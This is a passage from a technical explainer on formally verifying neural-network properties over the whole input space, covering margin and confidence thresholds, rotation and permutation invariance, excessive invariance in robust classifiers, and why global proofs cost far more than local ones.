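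A model can satisfy these conditions, but an ordinarily trained one may not. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a work on decision-tree classifiers, objects that global properties of this kind are sound but overly conservative because they ignore which inputs are likely. It cites Chen and colleagues' experiments, where stability could be verified only for models that they had trained to have it. Such training reduces performance modestly. Their detector of Twitter spam accounts, an ensemble of logical rules and not a neural network, satisfies five global properties. Its true positive rate is 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than a standard model's that satisfies none.

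### Exempting inputs near a boundary

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen still require that the class not change, but only for inputs with a margin of at least δ. This breaks the chain, because the margin shrinks as the 3 fades into the 7, and once it drops below δ the next step is allowed to change the class. In a network that meets this condition, a band of low-margin inputs at least ε wide separates the inputs with a margin of at least δ from the nearest decision boundary.

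For each class, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest δ at which the condition holds. In the two-input network with ε = 0.1, that value is 0.2. The score changes by at most 0.2, so any input with a larger margin keeps its class. An input with a smaller margin may change class. For example, (0.84, 0.84) belongs to class A with a margin of 0.18, but lowering both inputs by 0.1 gives (0.74, 0.74), which belongs to class B.

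The definition also works for perturbations other than ε-balls, such as rotation, with x′ as the perturbed version of x. Another variant forbids the network's prediction from changing only when it changes to a particular class. For instance, a developer might tolerate a network that classifies a perturbed image of a dog as a cat, but not one that classifies it as a truck.

The condition does not protect inputs with a margin below δ. Raising δ makes the condition easier to satisfy because it exempts more inputs. If δ exceeds the largest margin the network produces, it exempts every input.

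A confidence threshold follows the same idea but uses probabilities in place of raw scores. The *softmax* function, which many classifiers apply at the end, converts the scores s_1, …, s_n into probabilities:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The confidence is the largest softmax probability. With two classes, it depends only on the margin m between the top two scores and equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With n classes, the same margin can produce any confidence between 1/(1 + (n − 1)·e^(−m)) and 1/(1 + e^(−m)), depending on how far the remaining scores are below the second highest. For ten classes and a margin of 1.1, this range runs from about 0.25 to 0.75.

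In their 2024 work on two-safety properties, Athavale and colleagues required every input within ε of a confidently classified input to get the same class. They took the idea from Chen and colleagues, who required that a sample classified as malicious with high confidence, such as 0.98, still be classified as malicious when an attacker changes only the features that are easy to change. For a small network that rates credit applicants, Athavale and colleagues proved robustness above a confidence of 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7.

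The required threshold can also be too high to be very useful. The 2024 work includes a fairness version of the condition, under which changing a person's ethnicity must not change a confident prediction. For a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the proof succeeded only above a confidence of 0.999. The verifier also found a real violation at 0.969.

### One confident input or two

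In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues named the 2024 condition *asymmetric*, because it applies when only one of the two inputs is confident, and proposed a weaker *symmetric* condition that applies only when both are. Suppose a network labels an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and altering a few pixels makes it predict a cat with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that the change is acceptable if the system rejects low-confidence predictions or passes them to a person. A system that acts on every prediction could still treat the dog as a cat, even if its network has been proved to satisfy the symmetric condition.

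A network with a single input x and two classes separates the two conditions. Class A has the score x and class B always has the score 0, so the network predicts A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise. Let τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. The confidence in A is e^x/(e^x + 1), which exceeds 0.75 when e^x > 3, that is, when x > ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Likewise, the confidence in B exceeds 0.75 when x < −ln 3.

The two confident regions are 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.20 apart, so two inputs at most 1.5 apart cannot lie in different confident regions, and the symmetric condition holds. The asymmetric condition fails because the network predicts A with confidence just above 0.75 at x = 1.1 but predicts B with confidence about 0.60 at x = −0.4, exactly 1.5 away.

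For this network, the asymmetric condition holds only up to ε = ln 3, half the distance that the symmetric condition allows. The factor of two follows from the halfway-point argument of Leino and colleagues. Under the asymmetric condition, every confident input is locally robust with radius ε, so confident inputs of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. Proving the asymmetric condition at ε therefore also proves the symmetric condition at 2ε. The reverse is not always true, because a boundary can lie much closer to one confident region than to the other.

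A verifier can sometimes prove the weaker, symmetric condition when it cannot prove the stronger, asymmetric one. One of the networks that Athavale and colleagues tested in 2026 recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings. With ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, they proved the symmetric condition in about 11 seconds. The asymmetric check timed out after two hours, so it is unknown whether that condition is false or just hard to prove.

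Leino and colleagues had earlier given the classifier an extra output, ⊥, for "abstain". Two inputs within ε of each other may not receive different ordinary classes, but either may receive ⊥. The inputs that receive ⊥ form a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. If the classifier abstains whenever its confidence is at most τ, this condition is the same as the symmetric one. They differ in practice because an abstention is part of the network's output, whereas a confidence threshold protects only the people who apply it.

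An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a small change to the input can turn a correct answer into no answer, though it cannot turn one answer into another. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition. Leino and colleagues therefore judge a network by its *verified-robust accuracy*, the fraction of inputs for which the classifier's answer is both correct and provably robust.

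### The network's own confidence

Whether a network meets a confidence condition depends on the scale of its scores as well as on its decision boundaries. If we divide both scores in the A/B example by 10, every input keeps its class, but the confident regions now begin at about 11 and −11, and the asymmetric condition holds easily at ε = 1.5. If the inputs range only from −5 to 5, none of them lies in a confident region, so both conditions hold vacuously. If we instead multiply the original scores by 10, the classes again stay the same, but the confident regions are only 0.22 apart and even the symmetric condition fails. Margin thresholds also depend on this scale, so a δ of 2 can be strict for one network and trivial for another.

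Athavale and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass vacuously. They regard this as a problem of *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Other researchers work on improving calibration, but a robustness proof does not show that a network is well calibrated.

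A partial safeguard is to look for at least one input whose confidence exceeds the threshold. In the 2026 experiments, Athavale and colleagues found such inputs for every network except the one for aircraft collision avoidance. Their proofs for that network may therefore cover no inputs.

Even if a network is well calibrated on average, proving that it is robust does not prove that it is correct. All of these conditions compare the network's outputs with one another, not with the right answer. A network that labels every handwritten 3, and all nearby images, as an 8 with 99% confidence can satisfy every condition in the table, and only a test on labelled images would reveal the mistake.

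## Writing rotation and translation invariance as a property of all inputs

Most verifiers check only whether a certain output stays non-negative for every input in a given box. The requirement that an image keep its class when rotated does not have this form, because it compares two runs of the network and applies only to certain pairs of inputs. Boetius and Leue convert such requirements into this form with two auxiliary networks, which they construct by hand because trained networks would only approximate the property.

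The generator, In, turns a point w from a box into the inputs to compare, and the checker, Sat, returns a single number, which is non-negative exactly when the outputs are acceptable. For a classifier f and a pair of inputs, the combined network computes

(x, x′) = In(w), then Sat(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)).

The classifier has the property if and only if this number is non-negative for every w in the box. The checker needs the inputs as well as the outputs because some conditions, such as a Lipschitz bound, depend on how far apart the inputs are. Any verifier that accepts networks with branching and rejoining layers can check whether the number is non-negative throughout the box. Boetius and Leue call α,β-CROWN a promising choice but report no experiments.

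### From monotonicity to a quarter-turn

Their first example is monotonicity, in the version where an output must not rise when a chosen input rises. The opposite version suits the two-input network from the first section, whose output on the unit square is y = x1 + max(x1, x2). Suppose that y must not fall when x1 rises. The generator takes two arbitrary inputs, compares their x1 values, and puts the smaller value into the first input and the larger into the second. A ReLU network can do this exactly, because

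max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

The checker computes y′ − y.

As published, however, the example lets all the other inputs differ freely, which makes the condition too strong. It would compare (0.5, 0.9), where y = 1.4, with (0.6, 0), where y = 1.2, and report a violation, although y fell only because x2 did. Two inputs with the same x1 would also need the same output, since neither x1 is smaller than the other, so the output could depend only on x1. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) describes the property that people usually want: if a loan applicant gets the loan, so should one who earns more, "all else being equal". To express this, the generator can take one input (x1, x2) and an extra value t, and produce (min(x1, t), x2) and (max(x1, t), x2). The two-input network satisfies this version.

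A quarter-turn is simpler to generate. Write a 2-by-2 image row by row as x = (a, b, c, d). A clockwise quarter-turn gives (c, a, d, b), which is the product Px with the matrix

```
    0 0 1 0
P = 1 0 0 0
    0 0 0 1
    0 1 0 0
```

P is a *permutation matrix*: each row and each column contains a single 1, so multiplying by P only rearranges the pixels. The box is all images with four brightness values between 0 and 1, and the generator is one linear layer, In(x) = (x, Px). If no score may change by more than δ, the checker is

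Sat = δ − max_j |f_j(x) − f_j(Px)|,

where f_j is the score of class j. Setting δ = 0 demands exact invariance of the scores. To demand only that the class stay the same, the checker can compute

Sat = max_j min_{i≠j} min( f_j(x) − f_i(x), f_j(Px) − f_i(Px) ),

which is non-negative exactly when some class j has the highest score in both runs. This is a small adaptation of how Boetius and Leue express "same class".

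As a test case, take a network with one output,

y = ReLU(a + d − b − c) + ReLU(b + c − a − d),

which measures how much brighter one diagonal of the image is than the other. A quarter-turn swaps the diagonals, so the two neurons exchange values and y stays the same. The property therefore holds with δ = 0. Interval arithmetic cannot prove it, because it finds only that y lies between 0 and 4 in each run, so that the two outputs might differ by 4. Splitting the problem according to which diagonal is brighter fixes the phase of all four neurons in the two copies, and the difference is then zero in both cases.

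The proof for quarter-turns also covers half-turns and three-quarter-turns, because the turned image Px is also in the box, so f(PPx) = f(Px) = f(x). With a tolerance δ, a half-turn may change a score by up to 2δ, but a three-quarter-turn by only up to δ, because it is a quarter-turn in the other direction. The group of eight that includes flips needs only one more proof, for a single flip. The same construction works for larger images with a larger P. For an equivariant network, such as one that traces outlines, the checker compares f(Px) with the turned output P·f(x).

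### One angle or a range of angles

At other angles, the new brightness of each pixel is a weighted average of four old ones. For a fixed angle, the weights are the same for every image. For example, when the image is turned by 10 degrees, the new brightness of the pixel one step to the right of a central pixel is the sum of 0.81 times its old brightness, 0.17 times that of a vertical neighbour, about 0.01 times that of the central pixel and less than 0.01 times that of the fourth pixel. Turning a 28-by-28 image by 10 degrees therefore means multiplying it by a fixed matrix R with 784 rows and at most four nonzero entries in each, so In(x) = (x, Rx) is again a single linear layer. Shifts by whole pixels are fixed matrices too, so a range of such shifts needs only a finite number of proofs.

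A range of angles makes the weights unknown. Between 0 and 10 degrees, the pixel's weight on its own old brightness p falls from 1 to 0.81 and its weight on the vertical neighbour's brightness q rises from 0 to 0.17. Leaving out the two smaller terms, the new brightness is

cos θ · (1 − sin θ) · p + cos θ · sin θ · q.

In a global proof, θ, p and q are all unknown, so the expression contains products of unknowns. A network of linear layers and ReLUs cannot compute such products exactly. A verifier can bound them, for example by placing the first term between 0.81·p and p. But if it bounds each product separately, it treats the pixels as unrelated, a weakness that per-pixel intervals already have for a single image.

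Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen run into both difficulties with their verifier, VHAGaR. They define rotation over a range of angles, but their implementation accepts only one fixed angle at a time. VHAGaR can handle a simpler product, a change of contrast that multiplies every pixel by the same unknown factor. On a digit classifier with only 20 hidden neurons, it solved the brightness problems, where the change adds an unknown amount to each pixel, in about 6 to 12 seconds on average. The contrast problems ran to the three-hour limit, although by then the bounds were close together. Marabou, an earlier verifier they used for comparison, does not support such products.

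The nearest-pixel rule used by VeriVis would avoid the products. It gives a finite list of pixel rearrangements, which is the same for all images of a given size, and each rearrangement is a fixed matrix. A global proof for a range of angles would therefore consist of one fixed-angle proof per matrix, although a large image can require tens of thousands of these proofs.

### Where repeated steps lead

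Suppose the condition has no tolerance and no exemptions, so that class(Tx) = class(x) for one fixed transformation T and every image x. Applying the condition repeatedly shows that x, Tx, TTx and so on must all have the same class. Whether a useful classifier can satisfy the condition therefore depends on which images repeating T produces.

Four quarter-turns restore an image, as do 28 one-pixel shifts of a 28-by-28 image if the column that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. Both transformations permute the pixels, so they can be undone, and each divides the images into separate orbits, which are sets of images that repeating the transformation turns into one another. Invariance requires the class to be constant within each orbit but lets it differ between orbits. Averaging any classifier's scores over the four turned versions of the input makes it invariant to quarter-turns, and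 some networks have the invariance built into their layers.

Ordinary image shifts do not wrap around. They fill the empty column with black, and this small difference changes the result completely. After 28 one-pixel shifts to the right, every column of the original has left the frame and the image is entirely black. Exact invariance to a single one-pixel shift therefore gives

class(x) = class(Tx) = … = class(T²⁸x) = class(black)

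for every image x, so the classifier has only one class. If the condition instead allows each score to change by δ per shift, every score of every image must lie within 28δ of the black image's score.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen claim more broadly that no non-trivial classifier satisfies the condition without exemptions for any non-trivial perturbation, because some inputs always lie close to a decision boundary. They define a non-trivial classifier as one that has at least two classes and assigns each of them to some input. The claim is true for epsilon-balls and for shifts that fill with black. It is also true for a fixed increase in brightness, because adding 0.1 to every pixel, with a cap at 1, turns any image white in ten steps.

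But it is false for quarter-turns. Consider a classifier that labels a 2-by-2 image "bright" if its four values add up to more than 2, and "dark" otherwise. Some images lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, but a quarter-turn never changes their label because it leaves the sum unchanged. Another counterexample is a VHAGaR perturbation that blackens a square at a fixed position, since a classifier that ignores those pixels satisfies the condition. The mistake does not affect the method, because later in the paper Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen allow for a perturbation that never changes the class, in which case the margin threshold they compute is practically zero.

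The chain of black-filled shifts passes through images in which the digit is partly or wholly out of the frame, and the class should not have to stay the same for those images. A margin threshold exempts them only if the network happens to classify them with low confidence. Seshia and colleagues suggest stating robustness in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. A *rendering* procedure turns a description of a scene into an image, and the network must give similar outputs for the images of any two similar scenes. If the description includes the position of the digit, the property can be limited to positions inside the frame, so the chain stops at the edge. This requires a formal description of the possible digits and a rendering procedure that the verifier can handle.

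### Small rotations add up, except on a grid

If an image has a brightness at every point of an unlimited plane instead of pixels, its rotations combine exactly, so two 1-degree turns equal one 2-degree turn. If a 1-degree turn never changes the class that a classifier assigns to any such image, 180 of these turns do not change it either, and the classifier must give an upside-down 6 the same class as an upright one. More generally, exact invariance to all rotations within some range, however narrow, implies invariance to all rotations. A developer therefore cannot require invariance within 30 degrees at every input without also requiring it at larger angles. Local certificates do not combine in this way, because a certificate for an upright 6 does not cover turns that start from a tilted one.

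The classifier can still have several classes in this setting, because images that are not rotations of each other remain in separate orbits.

The argument fails for images made of pixels, because interpolation makes two small turns differ from one large turn. The earlier image is black except for one white pixel, one step to the right of the central pixel. A quarter-turn moves the white pixel directly above or below the centre and keeps its full brightness of 1. A 45-degree turn spreads it over three pixels, with brightness 0.21, 0.59 and 0.21. A second 45-degree turn blends these values again, and the pixel that should be white has a brightness of only 0.38. Proving invariance to 45-degree turns therefore does not prove it for quarter-turns.

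Repeated interpolation eventually fades any image towards black. Suppose that a 28-by-28 image turns about its true centre, which lies between pixels, by 10 degrees at a time. To compute a pixel's new brightness, the software looks up a point at the same distance from the centre and blends the four pixels around it. At least one of those four is farther from the centre than the point. That pixel was itself blended from one still farther out in the previous turn, and tracing this back through enough turns leads outside the frame, where the software fills in black. Every pixel therefore ends up with some black blended into it.

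Exact invariance to this one rotation then has nearly the same effect as exact invariance to a black-filled shift. If the classifier gives the black image a class with a positive margin, it gives all sufficiently dark images the same class, and invariance then requires that class for every image that becomes that dark under repeated rotation. If the grid has a pixel exactly at the centre, that pixel never changes, and the image fades towards a pattern that depends only on that pixel's brightness. A useful invariance condition for interpolated rotation therefore needs a tolerance or an exemption, although one for true rotation does not.

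### Other properties in the same form

The generator and checker can express many other requirements. In this table, the score difference is the largest change in any class score between two runs.

| Property | Unknowns | Inputs compared | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | x, and a change τ of at most ε per pixel | x and x + τ, cut off at the limits of the domain | score difference at most δ |
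| Lipschitz | x and x′ | x and x′ | score difference at most K·‖x − x′‖ |
| Permutation invariance | x | x and Px | score difference at most δ |
| Dependency fairness | all of a person's attributes except a sensitive one | one copy of the person for each value of the sensitive attribute | same class for all copies |

For images with 784 pixels, bounded change has 1,568 unknowns and permutation invariance has 784, because P determines the second input completely.

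Permutation invariance matters for data without a natural order, such as a *point cloud*, a list of points measured on the surface of an object. The order in which a scanner lists the points should not affect the result. A thousand points have 1000! possible orders, but exact invariance needs only two proofs, one for swapping the first two points and one for moving every point one place along the list, with the last going to the front. Repeating and combining these two steps can produce every other order.

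Real measurements also contain noise. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) combines the two requirements for graphs, point clouds and molecules. Its definition lets an attacker perturb and transform the input, then undoes the transformation on the output before measuring the change. The permitted transformations are the symmetries of the task, so a network that lacks one of them can fail even without noise.

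Dependency fairness compares as many runs as the sensitive attribute has values, so it is not always a two-safety property as written. Boetius and Leue include it as an example but consider it too simple as a standard of fairness. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, which is known not to ensure fairness in practice. Seshia and colleagues list other kinds of fairness that cannot be expressed by comparing a few runs. *Demographic parity*, for example, requires that the probability of a given decision across a whole population not depend on the sensitive attribute.

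### Invariances that a classifier should not have

A classifier that gives every image the same class satisfies every invariance described here, with δ = 0. Some invariances also limit how accurate a classifier can be.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses digits rotated by 180° to distinguish three cases. Invariance is *correct* for a 0, which remains a 0, and *incorrect* for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is *extrinsic* for a 4, because an upside-down 4 does not occur in the data.

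They also calculate the minimum error that an incorrect invariance causes. An invariant classifier must give every image in an orbit the same label, so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common label there and misclassifying the rest. If an orbit contains two images with different labels, which make up 30% and 40% of all the data, the classifier must be wrong at least 30% of the time. Similarly, suppose that 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of a set of digits, and that each 9 is exactly as common as the 6 it becomes when rotated by a half-turn. A classifier invariant to half-turns must then misclassify at least a tenth of all the digits. The bound is tight, because a classifier free to choose any label for each orbit can reach it.

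The effect of extrinsic invariance is less settled. It doesn't force errors of this kind, because the transformed images never occur. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that it may help a network learn, but Wang and colleagues show that it can also do harm. A global proof must still cover upside-down 4s, because it quantifies over every possible image.

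Classifiers can also have harmful invariances that nobody specified. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a network that can be run backwards. Its final layer has as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Some of these are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the classification. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was about as accurate as standard classifiers of the time, with an error rate of 29.5%, against 28.7% for VGG-19. An approximate version of the attack also worked on ResNet152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards.

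They attribute the problem partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence in the image. If a few features are enough to predict the label on the training data, the network can ignore everything else.

Training for robustness can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to be robust in an epsilon-ball were more vulnerable to changes of this kind than undefended ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then tested a certified digit classifier, which had a proof for 87% of the test images that it would give the correct label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

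A change of 0.4 can darken a white stroke to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4, which is enough to turn some digits into others. Tramèr and colleagues made some such changes by hand and searched for others automatically, by finding the most similar image of another digit after small rotations and shifts. People gave a new label to 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automatic set and 12% of the handmade set. The proof was correct, but the property was wrong because it required the classifier to keep its answer on images that had become a different digit.

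A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one would always have to place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Seshia and colleagues similarly argue that when a network imitates human perception, it is very hard and perhaps impossible to specify formally what it should do.

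Later work suggests that training can reduce the conflict without removing it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier on ordinary adversarial examples at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy on such examples rose from 0% to 88.9%, but its accuracy on 100 handmade images from Tramèr and colleagues fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example gave 79.0% and 71.0%, respectively. The automatic method of Tramèr and colleagues often failed to change the digit that people saw, so Rauter and colleagues asked ten people to relabel 500 of its images. When they retrained a standard classifier with the method's own labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

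*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies changes so large that the original object is no longer recognisable. On CIFAR-10, Borji altered photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while the classifier kept its original label with almost 100% confidence. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of them. Most of the evidence that people cannot recognise the images comes from networks like this one, used in place of people, because the pilot study had only five participants. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. Confidence thresholds exempt only inputs that the network is unsure about, so they would not exempt these images.

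A verifier can search for unwanted invariance directly if a formal rule states which inputs must have different outputs. *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of a network, as in a robustness proof, but requires their outputs to be equal and looks for the two inputs that are farthest apart. If the largest distance is zero, no two different inputs in the region share an output. The method is mainly applied to networks that predict the next state of a physical system, where two different states should not lead to the same successor. An image classifier, however, has to give many different images the same class, so a shared output is a fault only if the images show different things. The verifier has no formal rule for deciding whether they do.

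## Why proofs over the whole input space cost so much more

Global and local properties are both given to the verifier as a ReLU network, a box of inputs and a condition on the output. For a global property, the network and the box are much larger, and the problem is hard even when both are small.

### A hard problem even with one copy

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence can be a list of every ReLU's phase. Fixing the phases makes the network linear, so a linear program can quickly find a counterexample with those phases. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly converted into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast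 method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and complete verifiers need exponential time in the worst case.

The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a verification problem, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes all of them hold. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause fails only if all three variables are 0, and the second only if a and b are 1 and c is 0. The output

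y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

therefore equals 1 if both clauses hold and 0 if one fails. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so a second output y2 adds up the term

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

and the same term for b and c. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, so a verifier that can always rule this out or find such an input can solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

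This network has only one hidden layer, so the difficulty does not depend on depth. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, verification with smooth functions such as the sigmoid is at least as hard, although its exact complexity is still unknown.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles in this form, each with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven tools solved all of them.

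A global check takes more computation because the problem is larger. The problem stays in the same complexity class as long as the generator and checker use only linear layers and ReLUs, since two copies of a ReLU network side by side are still a ReLU network.

### Two copies and many pairs of classes

If one copy of the network has N unstable neurons, two copies have 2N, which squares the maximum number of cases from 2^N to 2^(2N). With 20 unstable neurons in each copy, the maximum rises from about a million cases to about a trillion.

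Many of these cases cannot occur, because the two inputs are related. In the two-input network from the first section, the second hidden neuron receives x1 − x2, which differs by at most 0.2 between two inputs that are within 0.1 of each other. If x1 − x2 is above 0.2 in one copy, the neuron must be active in both. But a verifier can use this only if it tracks the relation between the copies. If it bounds each copy separately, it can prove only that the two outputs differ by at most 2, although the true maximum is 0.2.

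A global check also has to compare more pairs of classes. In a local check of a digit classifier, the correct class is known, so the verifier compares its score with nine others. In a global check, the first input can have any of the ten classes and the second any of the other nine, which makes 90 ordered pairs. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a local check needs 999 comparisons and a global check has 999,000 pairs. If swapping the two inputs leaves the condition unchanged, half of the pairs are enough. The checker of Boetius and Leue can combine all the pairs into a single query, but the comparisons then become extra neurons in the network. Fukuda and colleagues avoid pairs by limiting the change in one score at a time, so covering all the scores of a digit classifier takes ten proofs.

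### From one angle to 784 pixels

For rotation, local and global checks differ most in how many quantities vary. This table counts them for a 28-by-28 image with brightness from 0 to 1.

| What the proof covers | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| One image, a range of angles | 1 angle |
| One image, an epsilon-ball with ε = 0.1 | 784 pixels, each over a range of at most 0.2 |
| Every image, one fixed angle | 784 pixels, each over the full range of 1 |
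| Every image, a range of angles | 784 pixels over the full range, and 1 angle |
| Every image, any change of up to 0.1 per pixel | 784 pixels over the full range, and 784 changes |

With one unknown, a verifier can make its bounds as tight as needed by cutting the range into pieces, as Super-DeepG did with 60 pieces of one degree each. If a global verifier cut the brightness range of each of the 784 pixels in half, it would have 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236, and every pixel could still vary by 0.5 within each box. Covering the 60 pieces of the angle as well would multiply the number of boxes by 60.

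Cutting up the input space does work for networks with few inputs. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark of controllers for physical systems in which the property must hold "everywhere in the state space", which they note is unusual in the competition. The networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 12 problems, and the runner-up solved 10.

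The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. In another benchmark, five tools solved all 32 problems on specially structured networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. But α,β-CROWN solved only 125 of 200 problems on two small vision transformers with 3,072 inputs and at most 76,000 parameters, even though each pixel value could change by only 1/255. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easiest problems.

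### Wider boxes make more neurons unstable

When a verifier cannot cut up the inputs, it has to split neurons, and the number of unstable neurons grows with the box. A neuron in the first layer computes

s = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn

before its ReLU. If every input can move by up to r from its value in some image, s can move by up to r·(|w1| + … + |wn|). Take a neuron with 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, so that their sizes add up to 39.2, and suppose that s = 1 for the original image. Ignoring the limits at black and white:

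- if an eighth of the pixels vary by up to 0.01, s stays between 0.95 and 1.05;
- if all the pixels vary by up to 0.01, s stays between 0.61 and 1.39;
- if all the pixels vary by up to 0.1, s ranges from −2.92 to 4.92, and the neuron is unstable.

Over the space of all images, s can vary by 19.6 in either direction from its value for a uniformly mid-grey image. The neuron is stable only if its bias b is large enough to outweigh this variation. A stable neuron computes either a linear function or zero for every image, so the network doesn't need its ReLU. Every first-layer neuron that contributes anything nonlinear is therefore unstable in a global proof.

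Wider ranges also worsen the approximation of each unstable neuron. If s lies between −r and r, the triangle relaxation allows an output as high as r/2 at s = 0, where the true output is 0. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, so more neurons there appear unstable.

Fukuda and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in a digit classifier when different shares of the input dimensions could vary. They used 45 verification problems for each share. The total of 2,068 ReLUs includes both copies of the network. The last column gives the maximum number of cases those unstable ReLUs could produce.

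| Share of inputs that vary | Average number of unstable ReLUs | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 17.2 | about 150,000 |
| One quarter | 36.0 | about 69 billion |
| One half | 83.4 | about 10^25 |
| All | 406.2 | about 10^122 |

The first two doublings of the share slightly more than double the number of unstable neurons, but the third multiplies it by almost five. The error grows from layer to layer, which probably explains part of this jump. Ordinary neuron splitting proved 39 more problems than bounds alone in the first row, but only 15 more in the last.

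Even the last row is far from a proof about every image. In their image experiments, Fukuda and colleagues compare pairs of inputs, as global robustness requires, but only within a small box around a given image. Each pixel can change by at most 12/256 in either direction, so even the widest box spans less than a tenth of each pixel's brightness range.

### Two copies of an aircraft controller

Fukuda and colleagues' experiments on the ACAS Xu networks do cover the full range of inputs. These networks compute whether and how sharply an aircraft should turn to avoid another. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so they are among the smallest networks with a practical use.

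In 2017, Katz and colleagues proposed having a verifier check their global condition on two copies of a network placed side by side. For ACAS Xu, the combined network has ten inputs and 600 ReLUs.

Since then, verification of single runs on these networks has improved greatly. The competition uses 186 problems, each about one run over part of the input space. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Fukuda and colleagues settled 109 of 230 global problems, which compared pairs of inputs up to 0.1 apart, with a limit of 420 seconds per problem. The two sets of problems differ, so these rates do not directly measure how much more computation global proofs need, but more than half of the global problems remained open on networks where single-run proofs now pose little difficulty.

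### How large a network local verifiers can handle

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for this network, proving 17 and finding a counterexample for the other. However, some of these problems let only a single pixel change, while others let every pixel change.

The networks in harder problems are smaller. One benchmark had 200 problems on two networks, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, that sort photographs into 100 classes. It left out images that a simple bound could certify. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded that one tool proved several of the vision-transformer problems in less than two seconds each, and that no other tool proved them.

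Memory is also a limit, because α,β-CROWN normally has to fit its computation onto one graphics processor (GPU). Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the computation across two GPUs. In a memory test on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory use per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. For deeper networks, though, their implementation had to use interval arithmetic for some intermediate bounds. The results were still sound, but in a six-layer digit classifier the bounds on the scores changed by as much as 792, which makes them useless for most proofs.

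Their second method divides only the storage of the weights across GPUs and gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU. It reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks when the verifier computed bounds without splitting. The largest network they proved a property of this way classifies photographs into 100 classes and has about 95 megabytes of weights. It also fit on one GPU, and dividing its weights saved no memory.

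The network's weights take up little of the memory when a verifier uses α,β-CROWN's full method. The tool bounds each unstable neuron from below by a line and adjusts the line's slope to get the best result. It stores separate slopes for every neuron in every subproblem it is working on. For one digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes. A global proof needs even more memory, because the two copies of the network can share weights but not slopes, and more unstable neurons mean more subproblems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that dividing the slopes between GPUs is the most important next step.

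### When the computer rounds

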